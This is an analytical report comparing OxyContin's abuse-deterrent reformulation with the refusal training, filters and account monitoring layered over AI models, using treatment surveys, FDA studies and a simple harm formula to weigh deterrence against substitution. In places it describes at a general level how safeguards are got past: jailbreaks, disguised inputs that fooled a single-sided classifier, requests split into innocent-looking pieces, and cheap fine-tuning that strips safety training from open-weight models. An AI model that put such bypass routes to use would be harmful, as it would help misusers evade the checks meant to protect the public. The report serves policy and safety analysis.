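# Do safeguards layered over a fully capable AI model deter misuse or redirect it? Evidence from abuse-deterrent drugs

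## How abuse-deterrent pills and AI refusal layers work

An abuse-deterrent formulation of a medicine has the same active ingredient as the ordinary version but is harder, or less rewarding, to crush, snort or inject. The best-known example is OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. Its maker, the American company Purdue Pharma, replaced the original tablet with an abuse-deterrent one in August 2010. Companies that run artificial intelligence (AI) models such as ChatGPT and Claude use a similar approach. A model that can teach chemistry or fix software may also be able to help someone make a weapon or break into a network. The company adds training and software that make the model withhold that help but don't remove its ability to give it.

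Abuse-deterrent pills and AI refusal layers both place a barrier over a capability that remains at full strength. Some people get past the barrier, while others give up on the product and turn to alternatives that may be safer or more dangerous. Whether the barrier reduces harm overall depends on how many people do each and how much harm results. Researchers have been able to study this with OxyContin since 2010, so the pill is a useful starting point for thinking about AI.

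### The original OxyContin and the 2010 tablet

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid about twice as potent as morphine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved OxyContin in December 1995. Its attraction was slow release, which let one tablet relieve pain for 12 hours, so patients needed fewer doses. To last that long, each tablet held more oxycodone than an ordinary one. Alpert, Powell and Pacula explain in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that the slow release depended on the patient swallowing the tablet whole. Crushing or dissolving it delivered the 12-hour dose all at once, causing a much stronger high and a much greater risk of addiction and fatal overdose.

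According to GAO's *OxyContin Abuse and Diversion and Efforts to Address the Problem* (2003), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, FDA officials had instead expected slow absorption to deter misuse. The first label stated that OxyContin had a lower potential for abuse than other oxycodone products. The officials had not recognised that people could dissolve the drug and inject it. The label also told patients not to crush the tablets, a routine precaution for slow-release medicines, and GAO thought this warning may have alerted misusers to crushing as a way to abuse the drug. The original OxyContin therefore already had a feature that FDA took for a safeguard, but FDA had misjudged what people determined to defeat it would do.

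The 2010 tablet spreads the oxycodone evenly through polyethylene oxide, a polymer that hardens the tablet and swells into a thick gel when wet. According to the Massachusetts Drug Formulary Commission's *Drug Monograph*, an assessment for a state list of interchangeable medicines, the polymer both controls the drug's release and makes misuse harder. Inside a patient, the gel forms gradually and releases the oxycodone over 12 hours. The hardness makes the tablet difficult to crush, and the gel is difficult to pass through a needle.

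FDA approved the new version in April 2010, and on August 10 Purdue told the agency that it had stopped shipping the old one. In *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products Covered by New Drug* (2013), FDA judged that the two tablets had the same therapeutic benefits but that the original's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, so it refused to accept generic copies of the original. Shipments of the easily crushed OxyContin ended on a known date and did not resume, which is a large part of why economists find the case useful.

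According to the same notice, FDA expected the new tablet to make injection difficult and reduce snorting because of two findings. In laboratory tests, the new tablet resisted crushing, breaking and dissolving better than the old one. Recreational drug users who snorted both versions, finely crushed, liked the new one less.

Nothing in the design stops a person from swallowing several tablets at once. FDA's 2015 guidance for drug companies, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*, called swallowing intact pills "the most common form of abuse" and acknowledged that no technology had yet proved able to deter it. The agency's web page *Abuse-Deterrent Opioid Analgesics* says the same about the products now on the market. The problem is hard to engineer away because a painkiller has to deliver its opioid to the patient, and a misuser's gut releases the drug just as a patient's does. At an FDA advisory meeting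 that the medical news site MDedge covered, some members worried that people who used to snort or inject OxyContin would switch to swallowing it.

For this reason, FDA counts a property as abuse-deterrent if studies show that it meaningfully deters abuse, even if it does not fully prevent it. The agency uses "abuse" for taking a drug to get a nonmedical effect, and "misuse" for taking it as a treatment but in the wrong way. AI companies use "misuse" for harmful use in general, and this report uses the word in that wider sense for both pills and models.

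The barrier also hinders some patients. People crushed the original tablets for medical reasons as well, for example to sprinkle the drug on food or give it through a feeding tube. In its guidance, FDA asks that opioids without abuse-deterrent properties stay available for patients who need them, such as hospice patients who have trouble swallowing.

### Other kinds of deterrent

OxyContin's hardness and gelling are physical and chemical barriers. Most other abuse-deterrent products use either barriers like these or one of a few other approaches. One is to add an antagonist, a second drug that blocks the opioid's effect. The maker can seal the antagonist inside the pill so that it does nothing when a patient swallows the pill whole but is released when someone crushes it. Embeda, for example, combines morphine with the antagonist naltrexone. Another approach is to add an unpleasant ingredient,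 such as one that irritates the nose of anyone who snorts the powder.

Some products change how the drug reaches the body. A slow-release injection or an implant under the skin leaves little for a misuser to tamper with. A prodrug becomes the active opioid only after the body's enzymes convert it. Makers can also combine methods. Hertz (2018), in *Overview of the November 14, 2018 AADPAC/DSaRM Meeting to Discuss NDA 209774*, described a proposed oxycodone product from SpecGx that used both barriers and aversive ingredients.

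A barrier makes misuse harder to carry out, while an antagonist or an irritant allows the attempt but makes it disappointing or unpleasant. All of these designs act on particular routes into the body, and FDA warned companies that blocking only one route may shift misuse to another. If a product resists snorting but not injection, people who used to snort it may start injecting it and end up worse off, because injection adds a risk of infectious disease.

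Before FDA approves an abuse-deterrent pill, the company normally runs laboratory studies of how much effort it takes to defeat the pill, then measures how much drug reaches the blood after tampering, and then gives the pill to experienced recreational users to see how much they like it. These studies cannot show what happens to abuse in the community, so FDA has a separate category of studies for the period after the pill goes on sale. Red-teaming, in which AI developers have testers try to break a safeguard before criminals do, is a close counterpart to the laboratory stage.

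### The parts of an AI refusal layer

A refusal layer is everything that makes a capable AI model withhold harmful help without removing its ability to give it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, about a model released in 2026, lists the parts used against cyber misuse: trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

Developers train a model to refuse requests after it has learned from enormous amounts of text. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the usual method. Developers show the model examples of good answers, people rate the answers it produces, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. When a request is dangerous, the highly rated answer can be a refusal. Developers also attack their own models and train them to handle the attacks. This adversarial training lags behind attackers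 because developers need examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new failures.

The training has to keep the model from refusing too much or too little. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) points out that people talk to ChatGPT about violence because of something in the news, a novel they are writing, or because they are frightened, and that the model should respond differently when a conversation moves towards a threat. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer needless refusals of harmless ones.

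Filters are programs separate from the model. An input filter looks for dangerous requests, an output filter looks for dangerous answers, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, explains how it builds its filters in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts from written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals (the most tightly controlled group under the chemical weapons treaty). Anthropic then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains the filters on them.

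Anthropic's earlier system judged the request and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that further testing found disguises that could fool a filter that saw only one of the two. The newer system reads both together. Doing that for every exchange would take a lot of computing power, so a lighter check, called a probe, comes first. It reads the model's internal calculations as it works and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful filter. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%. In a month of real traffic, the system refused only 0.05% of harmless queries, the AI equivalent of patients who cannot swallow a hard tablet.

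Account monitoring acts on the user, whereas training and filters act on a single conversation. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide for policymakers written when GPT-4 was current, describes a typical sequence in which a user who keeps triggering the filter may get a warning, then reduced access, then a ban. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers who build on its models, says that the company can block an individual user and that repeated violations can lead to a whole organisation losing access. It also asks those developers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, an obvious way around a block. OpenAI has also said that it may send prompts that appear unsafe to a safer or less capable model, according to the cybersecurity news site SC Media.

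### What stays underneath

Unlike these measures, other techniques aim to take the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Bengio and colleagues describe filtering the training data so that a model never learns certain things, and "unlearning" methods that try to suppress an ability the model has already acquired. Either would be like putting less oxycodone in the pill. Both are promising, according to the review, but making unlearning robust has so far proved difficult.

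The clearest sign that refusal training leaves the capability in place comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run privately and alter. Clifford cites a study in which researchers undid the safety training of several of Meta's Llama models for under $200. The low cost suggests that the capability was still largely intact. Filters and account monitoring are even weaker in this setting, since a person running a model at home can switch off the filters and has no account for the developer to close.

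People can get around abuse-deterrent pills by swallowing more of them, and they can get around an AI model's refusals by making requests that look innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company's models consistently refused openly malicious requests from the hackers it had caught. Those hackers mostly asked for things that looked innocent, and probably misused the results elsewhere. The model is meant to answer ordinary requests, just as the tablet is meant to relieve pain, so a filter strict enough to stop this kind of misuse would also block many legitimate customers.

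The table below lines up the two cases.

| | Reformulated OxyContin | AI model with a refusal layer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability that remains | Oxycodone at full strength | What the model learned in training |
| Safeguard | Polymer that hardens the tablet and gels when wet | Refusal training, input and output filters, account monitoring |
| Intended use | Swallowing the tablet as prescribed | Harmless requests |
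| Cost to legitimate users | Patients who need to crush their medicine cannot | Some harmless requests meet a refusal |
| Getting past the safeguard | Tampering with the tablet | Jailbreak |
| Misuse the safeguard leaves open | Swallowing several tablets | Innocent-looking requests with a harmful purpose |
| Possible substitutes | Other prescription opioids, heroin | Another company's model, an open-weight model, other tools |

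The analogy is imperfect. A pill, for instance, has no equivalent of account monitoring. The closest thing in medicine is the prescription databases that American states run to spot suspicious patterns, which are part of the health system rather than the pill.

### Counting the harm

Discussions of safeguards often conflate outcomes that need separate names. *Circumvention* means using the same product in the blocked way despite its safeguard. A *jailbreak* circumvents an AI model's refusal layer through what the user types or uploads.

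*Substitution* is giving up the safeguarded product for another that serves the same purpose. In its guidance on generic medicines, FDA warned that misusers might seek out a generic pill if it were easier to abuse than the brand-name original. Substitution is not automatic. Alpert and colleagues note that heroin is pharmacologically similar to prescription opioids, but that switching to it brings the extra burdens of obtaining and using an illegal drug. How many people switch depends on who they are and what they can get, so the amount of substitution has to be measured.

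*Deterrence* means that people give up misuse, or never start, because of the safeguard. The *net effect* is the change in total harm across all products, including any harm from circumvention and substitution.

A simple rule connects these. Take everyone who misused the product before the safeguard arrived. Afterwards a share *c* continue to misuse it, a share *s* substitute something else, and a share *q* quit, so that *c* + *s* + *q* = 1. Let *k* be the harm a continuing misuser does now, relative to before. Let *r* be the *relative harm* of the substitute: the harm a misuser does with it, divided by the harm the same misuser did with the original product. People who quit add nothing, which leaves

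**harm after ÷ harm before = *c*·*k* + *s*·*r***

Total harm falls if the result is below 1 and rises if it is above 1.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40% of misusers continue, 50% substitute and 10% quit, and that those who continue do as much harm as before (*c* = 0.4, *s* = 0.5, *q* = 0.1, *k* = 1). Total harm is then 0.4 + 0.5*r* times its previous level, so it falls only if *r* is below 1.2. If the substitute is half as harmful as the original, total harm falls to 65% of its previous level. If the substitute is twice as harmful, total harm rises to 140%, even though 60% of misusers have stopped misusing the original product.

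A safeguard that drives off most misusers can still fail to reduce overall harm if the substitute is even moderately worse than the original. When *k* is 1, the people who continue cancel out of the comparison, and the break-even value of *r* is 1 + *q*/*s*. In the example, one person quits for every five who substitute, so the substitute can be at most a fifth worse than the original. Making the barrier harder to get past does not change that threshold unless it also changes the ratio of quitters to substituters, so how rarely people defeat a safeguard is not enough to judge it by.

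In practice, *k* may not be 1. The share *c* includes both people who circumvent the safeguard and people who turn to a use it never blocked, such as swallowing more tablets. If swallowing does less harm than injecting did, *k* falls. In the invented example, lowering *k* to 0.7 raises the break-even value of *r* from 1.2 to 1.44. If people move from snorting to injecting, as FDA feared for half-protected products, *k* could exceed 1. At 1.25, total harm falls only if the substitute is less harmful than the original.

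We have some direct reason to expect *k* below 1 for AI models, because a jailbreak can make the model's answers worse. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks cut its model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, from 74% to as low as 32%. But the loss varied a lot by type of jailbreak, which Anthropic took as a warning that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability. Test scores are also only a rough measure of the harm a jailbroken model could do.

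The rule gives every misuser equal weight, though some do more harm than others. If light users are the ones who quit, counting people makes the safeguard look better than it is. Suppose the 10% who quit in the example had been doing only 2% of the harm, the substituters 50% and the continuers 48%. The break-even value of *r* then falls from 1.2 to 1.04. Where the data allow, *c*, *s* and *q* should be shares of the original harm instead of shares of people. Someone who keeps misusing the old product and also takes up a new one has to be counted partly as a continuer and partly as a substituter.

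The rule also leaves out two groups of people. It counts only those who were already misusing the product, so it misses people who never start because of the safeguard, which makes the safeguard look worse than it is. It also misses new users of the substitute. When many people switch to a substitute at once, its market can grow, bringing more sellers, easier access, and users who had never touched the original product. Leaving the harm to these users out of *c*·*k* + *s*·*r* makes the safeguard look better than it is.

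## Three views of what such safeguards achieve

People who make or study these safeguards disagree about how many misusers quit, how many switch, and how much harm the switching causes. On the deterrence view, most misusers are not very determined, so extra effort stops them even if the safeguard is imperfect. On the redirection view, the demand remains and moves to another product, which may be more harmful. On the conditional view, either result can happen, depending on who the misusers are and what else they can get.

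### Deterrence

Dart, Iwanicki and colleagues (2017) defend the deterrence view for drugs in detail in *Do abuse deterrent opioid formulations work?*, a review of more than 40 reports. They write that supporters compare abuse-deterrent pills to seat belts, because the pills do not prevent abuse completely but reduce harm by cutting down on chewing, snorting and injecting.

According to Dart and colleagues, abuse often starts with swallowing too many intact tablets and then moves on to chewing them. The argument is that a tablet that resists chewing makes that step harder, including for people who would never have looked for a way around it.

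The next premise is that tamper-resistant pills are worth less to misusers. Dart and colleagues point to the street price of OxyContin, which fell 36% in the year after the reformulation even though doctors were prescribing less of it. If a shortage of pills had caused the drop in abuse, the price should have risen. Its fall suggests that people wanted the pills less. Dart and colleagues conclude that an incremental improvement like this is worth having.

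The price argument counts against the explanation they had in mind, that cautious doctors had cut the supply. It is much less useful for distinguishing deterrence from redirection, because demand for OxyContin falls whether its users quit or switch to heroin. In their own account of "doctor shopping" (visiting several doctors to collect prescriptions), misusers simply get a different drug prescribed. The review found that abuse of the reformulated drug fell by 10% to 90%, depending on the measure and the follow-up, but this doesn't establish whether opioid abuse as a whole fell.

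AI developers also defend safeguards that they expect people to beat sometimes. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under "ASL-3", its name for stronger protections against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that the first version "will almost certainly not be perfect". Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the measures target universal jailbreaks, which unlock the model for nearly any question, and are not meant to stop someone from extracting a single common fact, such as the chemical formula for sarin. The company expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to detect them and improve its defences. Its reasoning seems to be that building a weapon requires many answers, so a safeguard that occasionally lets one through can still prevent a novice from succeeding.

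*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is more explicit about whom a safeguard has to stop. A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk, and several of the people who wrote this one work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their misuser is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who needs more than two weeks to attempt anything on a large scale. The novice will spend only a limited amount of time, so a safeguard that can be beaten still works if getting past it takes longer than the model's help saves.

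To quantify this, Clymer and colleagues assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and that novices make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not the model is guarded. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but think a developer can err on the side of caution.

In this model, a frustrated novice can run out of time but never tries a different AI system. The baseline is a world in which nobody has deployed the assistant, which suits a developer who has to show that its product adds little risk. Substitutes make that easier to show, since a product adds less risk if the novice could have got the same help elsewhere. But for the same reason, the calculation can overstate how much harm the safeguard prevents.

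### Redirection

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that abuse-deterrent opioids redirect misuse. People who wanted the drug still want it after the pill changes, and they can still swallow it. Those who aren't satisfied with that can turn to heroin, which sells for about a fifth of the street price of prescription opioids by one former health official's estimate. Heroin brings a higher risk of overdose, dangerous additives and infection, so even a barrier that works perfectly on the pill could leave the pill's users worse off.

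Cato relies heavily on a 2017 working paper in which the economists William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power concluded that heroin deaths had replaced other opioid deaths one for one after the OxyContin reformulation. Cato also cites another painkiller, Opana ER. After its maker made it hard to crush and snort in 2012, many users began injecting it instead of switching to a different drug, and health officials tied shared needles to an HIV outbreak of roughly 190 people in Indiana.

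Cato also compares abuse-deterrent opioids to the treatment of industrial alcohol during Prohibition. The US government had manufacturers add toxic or foul-tasting chemicals to the alcohol, and bootleggers redistilled it to make it drinkable. In 1926 the Treasury ordered a more poisonous recipe, and by 1933 the programme had killed an estimated 10,000 people. The episode shows how persistent demand can be, but the parallel is strained because the government was knowingly adding poison, whereas the polymer in OxyContin is meant to make tampering difficult. The drinkers who died were also still using the treated alcohol, so their deaths illustrate dangerous circumvention more than substitution of another product.

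Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that limiting access to open-weight AI models may move risks instead of reducing them. Many countries and organisations need AI and cannot train their own. Existing models are easy to copy across borders, so no single government can contain them. If governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign providers and smuggled chips. The main drawback is that nobody can see what they are doing.

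Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This is good evidence that demand can survive a ban, but weaker evidence about refusal layers, because an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot to write a report is very different from someone who has just been refused a weapon recipe. Gomes also qualifies the position. Supervised alternatives, on this account, would keep more activity in view but would not retain people who specifically want to evade oversight, and those are the people a refusal layer most needs to stop.

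The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) argues that an open-weight model with its refusals removed is close to an ideal technology for terrorists, because it is cheap, simple to use and hard to detect. It still concludes that developers should build refusals that nobody can remove without ruining the model. Someone can therefore believe that misusers are able to switch to open-weight models and still want stronger safeguards, provided the safeguards cover those models too.

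### The conditional view

In drug economics, the conditional view is close to the ordinary theory of substitutes. A harder tablet makes one drug more difficult to misuse, and what people do next depends on how much they want an opioid and what the alternatives cost. Alpert, Powell and Pacula applied this idea to OxyContin. They warned that disrupting its supply may increase the use of substitutes such as heroin, and tested this by comparing states with different levels of earlier misuse. Cato draws a broader conclusion, citing their study as evidence against abuse-deterrent drugs in general.

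*Reframing the Overdose Crisis* (Eisenkraft Klein, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Purdue replaced OxyContin in Canada in 2012, just as its patent was expiring. Six companies then began making generic versions without the barrier. The FDA had refused to accept generic copies of the original tablet in the United States, but in Canada a misuser's closest substitute was a legal generic of the same drug. Even so, a Health Canada official told senators that there was no known diversion of the generic to illicit use, which suggests that a substitute can be available without many misusers taking it up.

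A safeguard's effect also depends on the kind of misuse. Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues note that snorting or injecting pills played no part in most Canadian opioid deaths. Even a tablet that prevented all tampering would not have prevented most of those deaths.

For AI, the conditional view usually appears as an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other models, search engines or older tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) propose a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst has to name the threat and the people behind it, then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst then assesses what the model adds and how easily defences could adapt, stating the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier misuse studies and found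 that six left out part of this assessment.

Their answers differed by type of harm. Open models added little to the automated search for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for that and defenders could use the models too. But the models made it much easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent, since people with no editing skills could now do it. The answer on software flaws dates from early 2024 and may no longer hold. By July 2026, British and American government evaluators had found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights are now public, completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step cyberattack, according to the Combating Terrorism Center.

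Kapoor and colleagues wrote about releasing model weights, but their logic also applies to refusals. If a misuser can get equally good help elsewhere, leaving a model unguarded adds little harm, so guarding it prevents little. OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of hands-on biological knowledge, and that open models from two Chinese companies did about as well.

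Every developer can cite other developers' releases to justify its own. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a series of releases can substantially increase risk even if each one looks acceptable by itself.

They also divide potential misusers into four groups. Ordinary users depend on published jailbreaks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can modify a model on a single machine, professional teams can retrain it fully, and the best-resourced actors can match the company that made it. Bengio and colleagues observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. This seems to support the deterrence view, but Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users may not need the skill, because they can download a model once a professional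 team has removed the safeguards and published the result.

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on AI capabilities are most justified when misuse would be very harmful, other measures are not enough, and the limits can avoid affecting most legitimate users. By these criteria, a safeguard that mostly hinders legitimate users such as novelists may not be worth having, but one that fails just as often against bioweapons may be.

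### Who funds and profits from each view

Purdue had a lot to gain from the deterrence view. Drug makers run the pre-approval studies of their own pills, and a reformulated drug can receive new patents just as the old ones expire, which keeps cheaper generics off the market. In Canada, according to Eisenkraft Klein and colleagues, Purdue lobbied policymakers, funded journals and advertised its new tablet as "far safer", while noting in small print that the clinical significance was not yet established. Some of the Canadian researchers who supported a mandate belonged to organisations with close links to the drug industry. A consultancy vice president in charge of pharmaceutical risk management services co-wrote the review by Dart and colleagues.

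Opponents of abuse-deterrent pills had interests too. The trade association for Canada's generic drug makers opposed a mandate that would have taken its members' crushable oxycodone off the market. Insurers disliked the price. Cato Institute writers cite an insurer's figures that abuse-deterrent products made up 1.9% of the opioids dispensed by the US veterans' health system in 2016 but 37% of its opioid spending. Cato objects to governments using force to keep adults from taking drugs, so it had reasons to oppose these pills before any heroin data was available.

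AI companies can benefit from either conclusion. If refusal layers deter misuse, a company that sells access to a closed model can justify releasing a more capable one and argue for restrictions on open-weight competitors. If misusers go elsewhere, a company has an excuse to spend less on safeguards or to publish its weights. Kapoor wrote the marginal-risk paper with a group that included employees of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which develop or host open models. Tse and colleagues include staff of Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, yet they recommend stricter capability limits for open models than for closed ones, against the company's interest.

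Researchers outside the companies have their own interests. Gomes advises a regional government in Brazil and argues that countries without large data centres need open models. *Guardrails Under Test* presents a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism and calls for more benchmarks built by specialists. It also objects that much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a small set of funders focused on catastrophic risk.

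This is a reason to check what each party chose to measure, not proof that the findings are wrong. A drug maker naturally tracks abuse of its own pill, and an AI company tracks jailbreaks of its own model. Both measures can improve while misuse continues with other drugs or models.

### Where the views part

The deterrence view can be correct even if some people beat the safeguard, as long as each success takes effort. It is less plausible if one person finds a method that everyone else can copy. For both pills and models, then, the effort needed to repeat a bypass matters more than whether anyone finds one.

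The disagreement over substitutes is sharper. OxyContin users could switch to heroin, but they had to buy it on an illegal market. For AI, the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that some other companies have added filters against bioweapon requests, so a blocked user who changes provider may be refused again. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight models specifically to disable their safeguards.

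The views also differ on how much harm the substitute does if people do switch. Heroin could be deadlier than the pill it replaced. An AI model with its safeguards removed may be less capable than the safeguarded one, which would limit the harm, but it also leaves no company able to notice a plot and report it.

The last dispute is whether OxyContin is a good guide to AI. Addiction keeps many opioid users looking for a supply long after a particular pill becomes hard to abuse. Someone who asks a chatbot about poisons may be acting on a passing impulse, and if so, a refusal could deter more people than a crush-resistant tablet did. But if the harm comes mainly from a few people with a settled plan, one of them finding a substitute could cause more harm than was prevented by deterring everyone who gave up.

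## How often people got past abuse-deterrent pills

Snorting and injecting of OxyContin fell after the 2010 reformulation but did not stop. Some people learned to defeat the new tablet's abuse deterrent, and others kept misusing the tablet by swallowing it whole. Estimates of how many people did each vary a lot, partly because researchers asked different groups and partly because they divided similar counts by different totals.

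### What people entering treatment reported

*Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States* (Cicero and Ellis, 2015) analysed an anonymous survey of 10,784 people entering drug treatment at more than 150 programmes in 48 states between January 2009 and June 2014. All had an opioid use disorder, and their main drug was either a prescription opioid or heroin. In the first half of 2009, 45.1% said they had abused OxyContin in the past month. By the second half of 2012, two years after the reformulation, the share had fallen to 26.0%. It then stayed between 25% and 30% until the study ended.

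Some of the initial fall may reflect a change in who was entering treatment. If more heroin users sought help, the share of respondents abusing OxyContin would shrink even if just as many people were abusing it. Heroin use among the respondents rose throughout these years. It rose fastest in the year after the reformulation and kept rising after OxyContin abuse had levelled off, which suggests that heroin was also spreading for other reasons.

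Cicero and Ellis asked 244 patients more detailed questions online in May and June 2014 to find out why so much OxyContin abuse remained. Of these patients, 153 had abused the original tablet. When asked whether the abuse-deterrent tablet had changed which drugs they used to get high, 51 said they had kept using OxyContin, 51 had replaced it with something else, and 5 had stopped using drugs altogether. The other 46 had never used OxyContin enough for the change to matter.

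Of the 37 people who gave a classifiable answer, 26 named heroin as their replacement, and most of them said it was cheaper or easier to get than other opioids. Ten of the 26 wanted a stronger high. Only one person had switched to a non-opioid drug. This sample is too small to estimate how large the shift to heroin was nationally.

Eighty-eight of the patients had used both versions of OxyContin to get high:

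- 38 (43%) had switched from mainly injecting or snorting the old tablet to mainly swallowing the new one.
- 30 (34%) had defeated the barrier and still mainly injected or snorted.
- 20 (23%) had mainly swallowed the old tablet and did the same with the new one.

Of the 68 people who had mainly snorted or injected the old tablet, 30 (44%) got past the barrier. That percentage overstates the success rate among all former snorters and injectors, because the 88 exclude anyone who gave up OxyContin without trying the new tablet.

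These figures describe each person's main way of taking the drug. Cicero and Ellis also asked about every route people had used. Non-oral use, which mostly means snorting and injecting, fell from 92.8% with the old tablet to 50.6% with the new one. So about half the people who tried the new version got past the barrier at least once, though only a third did so as their main way of taking it.

The difference fits what the patients said about effort. One had searched the internet for other users' experiences and reported, "It was time consuming, but it worked." Another had to learn how to make the new tablet injectable. Cicero and Ellis weren't surprised that people succeeded, because some of the websites were so sophisticated. They also thought that if the work became demanding enough, many people would decide it wasn't worth it and swallow the drug or choose another one. People who find instructions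 online don't have to discover a method, but they still have to carry it out.

### What these answers imply for total harm

The interviews give rough values for *c* and *s* in the rule that harm after ÷ harm before = *c*·*k* + *s*·*r*. Of the 107 people left after excluding the 46 light users, 51 continued, 51 substituted and 5 quit. If the people who continued did as much harm as before (*k* = 1), total harm fell only if the replacement drugs were less than about 10% more harmful than the original OxyContin (*r* < 56/51, or about 1.1). The most common replacement was heroin, so that condition would be hard to meet.

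But *k* was probably below 1, because many people moved from injecting or snorting to swallowing. *Motivations, perceived risk, and tampering of XTAMPZA ER and abuse-deterrent opioid drugs* (Burkett, Dart and Black, 2025) cites research that found the risk of death or a major medical problem was 2.24 times as high for people who inhaled prescription opioids as for people who swallowed them, and 2.6 times as high for people who injected them.

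These ratios allow a rough estimate of *k*. Suppose snorting or injecting does 2.4 times as much harm as swallowing. With the old tablet, 68 of the 88 people mainly snorted or injected and 20 swallowed, for a total of 68 × 2.4 + 20 = 183 units of harm. With the new tablet, 30 snorted or injected and 58 swallowed, for a total of 30 × 2.4 + 58 = 130. Dividing 130 by 183 gives a *k* of about 0.7. The break-even value of *r* then rises from 1.1 to about 1.4, so a moderately worse substitute would no longer cancel out the benefit.

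This is only an illustration. It assumes that the 51 people who continued changed routes in the same proportions as the 88 who had tried both tablets, but these are overlapping but different groups. The risk ratios also compare different people, and those who inject may be in more danger for reasons other than injecting. Someone who used to inject may also swallow several tablets at once to make up for the weaker effect.

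There were also only 5 quitters, compared with 51 substituters, so a standard 95% interval for the break-even value at *k* = 1 runs from about 1.03 to 1.24.

The main problem with the sample is that everyone in it was entering treatment for an opioid problem, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix that. Someone who gave up opioids in 2010 because the new tablet was too much trouble would have had little reason to enter treatment in 2014. The sample therefore probably misses many of the people the safeguard deterred, which makes the tablet look less effective than it was. It also misses anyone who switched to heroin and died before 2014, which makes the tablet look better than it was. Casual users, who may have been easier to deter, are mostly absent too.

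Cicero and Ellis point out further limits. The patients in the smaller study needed an internet connection and had to volunteer, and some people enter treatment only because a court or their family makes them. Cicero and Ellis also could not tell from the data whether the new tablet stopped people who swallowed OxyContin from moving on to snorting or injecting it, an effect they thought potentially very important.

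### The studies FDA required

FDA required Purdue to do four studies of the new tablet after it went on sale. In September 2020 the agency brought the results to a panel of outside advisers. According to the agenda, FDA's *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2020), the panel had to consider whether the reformulation had meaningfully reduced abuse, misuse and overdose, and how it had affected public health more broadly.

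Purdue's best result came from the first study, which used 66,897 assessments of people being evaluated for drug or alcohol problems by clinics and other services. Non-oral abuse of OxyContin fell by as much as 52% right after the change. The published version, *Evaluating the effectiveness of reformulated extended-release oxycodone with abuse-deterrent properties* (2023), compares the two years before the reformulation with the four years after the changeover. Averaged over those periods, the drop was about 30%. Abuse of the comparison drugs, which included slow-release morphine and hydrocodone, did not follow the same pattern, so a general decline in opioid abuse probably does not explain the whole drop. Purdue paid for the study, and one of its authors worked for the company at the time.

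The second study covered 308,465 calls to poison centres. Calls about intentional OxyContin exposures dropped by up to 28% immediately after the reformulation, but MDedge reports that FDA could not tell whether the new tablet or other trends had caused the drop. The third covered 63,528 people entering methadone clinics and other treatment programmes. OxyContin abuse fell by up to 27% relative to the comparison drugs, but the data did not show how people had taken the drug. FDA called these results mixed and did not find them compelling.

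In the fourth study, *An Evaluation of the Effect of the OxyContin Reformulation*, Beachler, Hall and colleagues (2022) looked for a change in overdoses. They used insurance and death records for 297,836 people who had received OxyContin and 659,673 who had received morphine, fentanyl patches or methadone. They compared the change in overdose rate between the two groups as a ratio, where a value above 1 means the rate improved more for OxyContin patients. The estimates ran from 0.90 to 1.05 among people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and from 1.10 to 1.22 among commercially insured patients. Beachler and colleagues concluded that they had not detected an overall effect.

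The results looked better for Purdue when Beachler and colleagues counted only the periods in which patients were taking no other opioid. The ratio for commercially insured patients then rose to between 1.64 and 1.85, a finding Purdue stressed before the meeting. According to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020), FDA staff accepted that overdoses had fallen among patients prescribed OxyContin alone but replied that few patients used it that way. The study also counted overdoses only among people who had received one of the drugs through their insurance, so it provides little evidence about people who bought OxyContin on the street.

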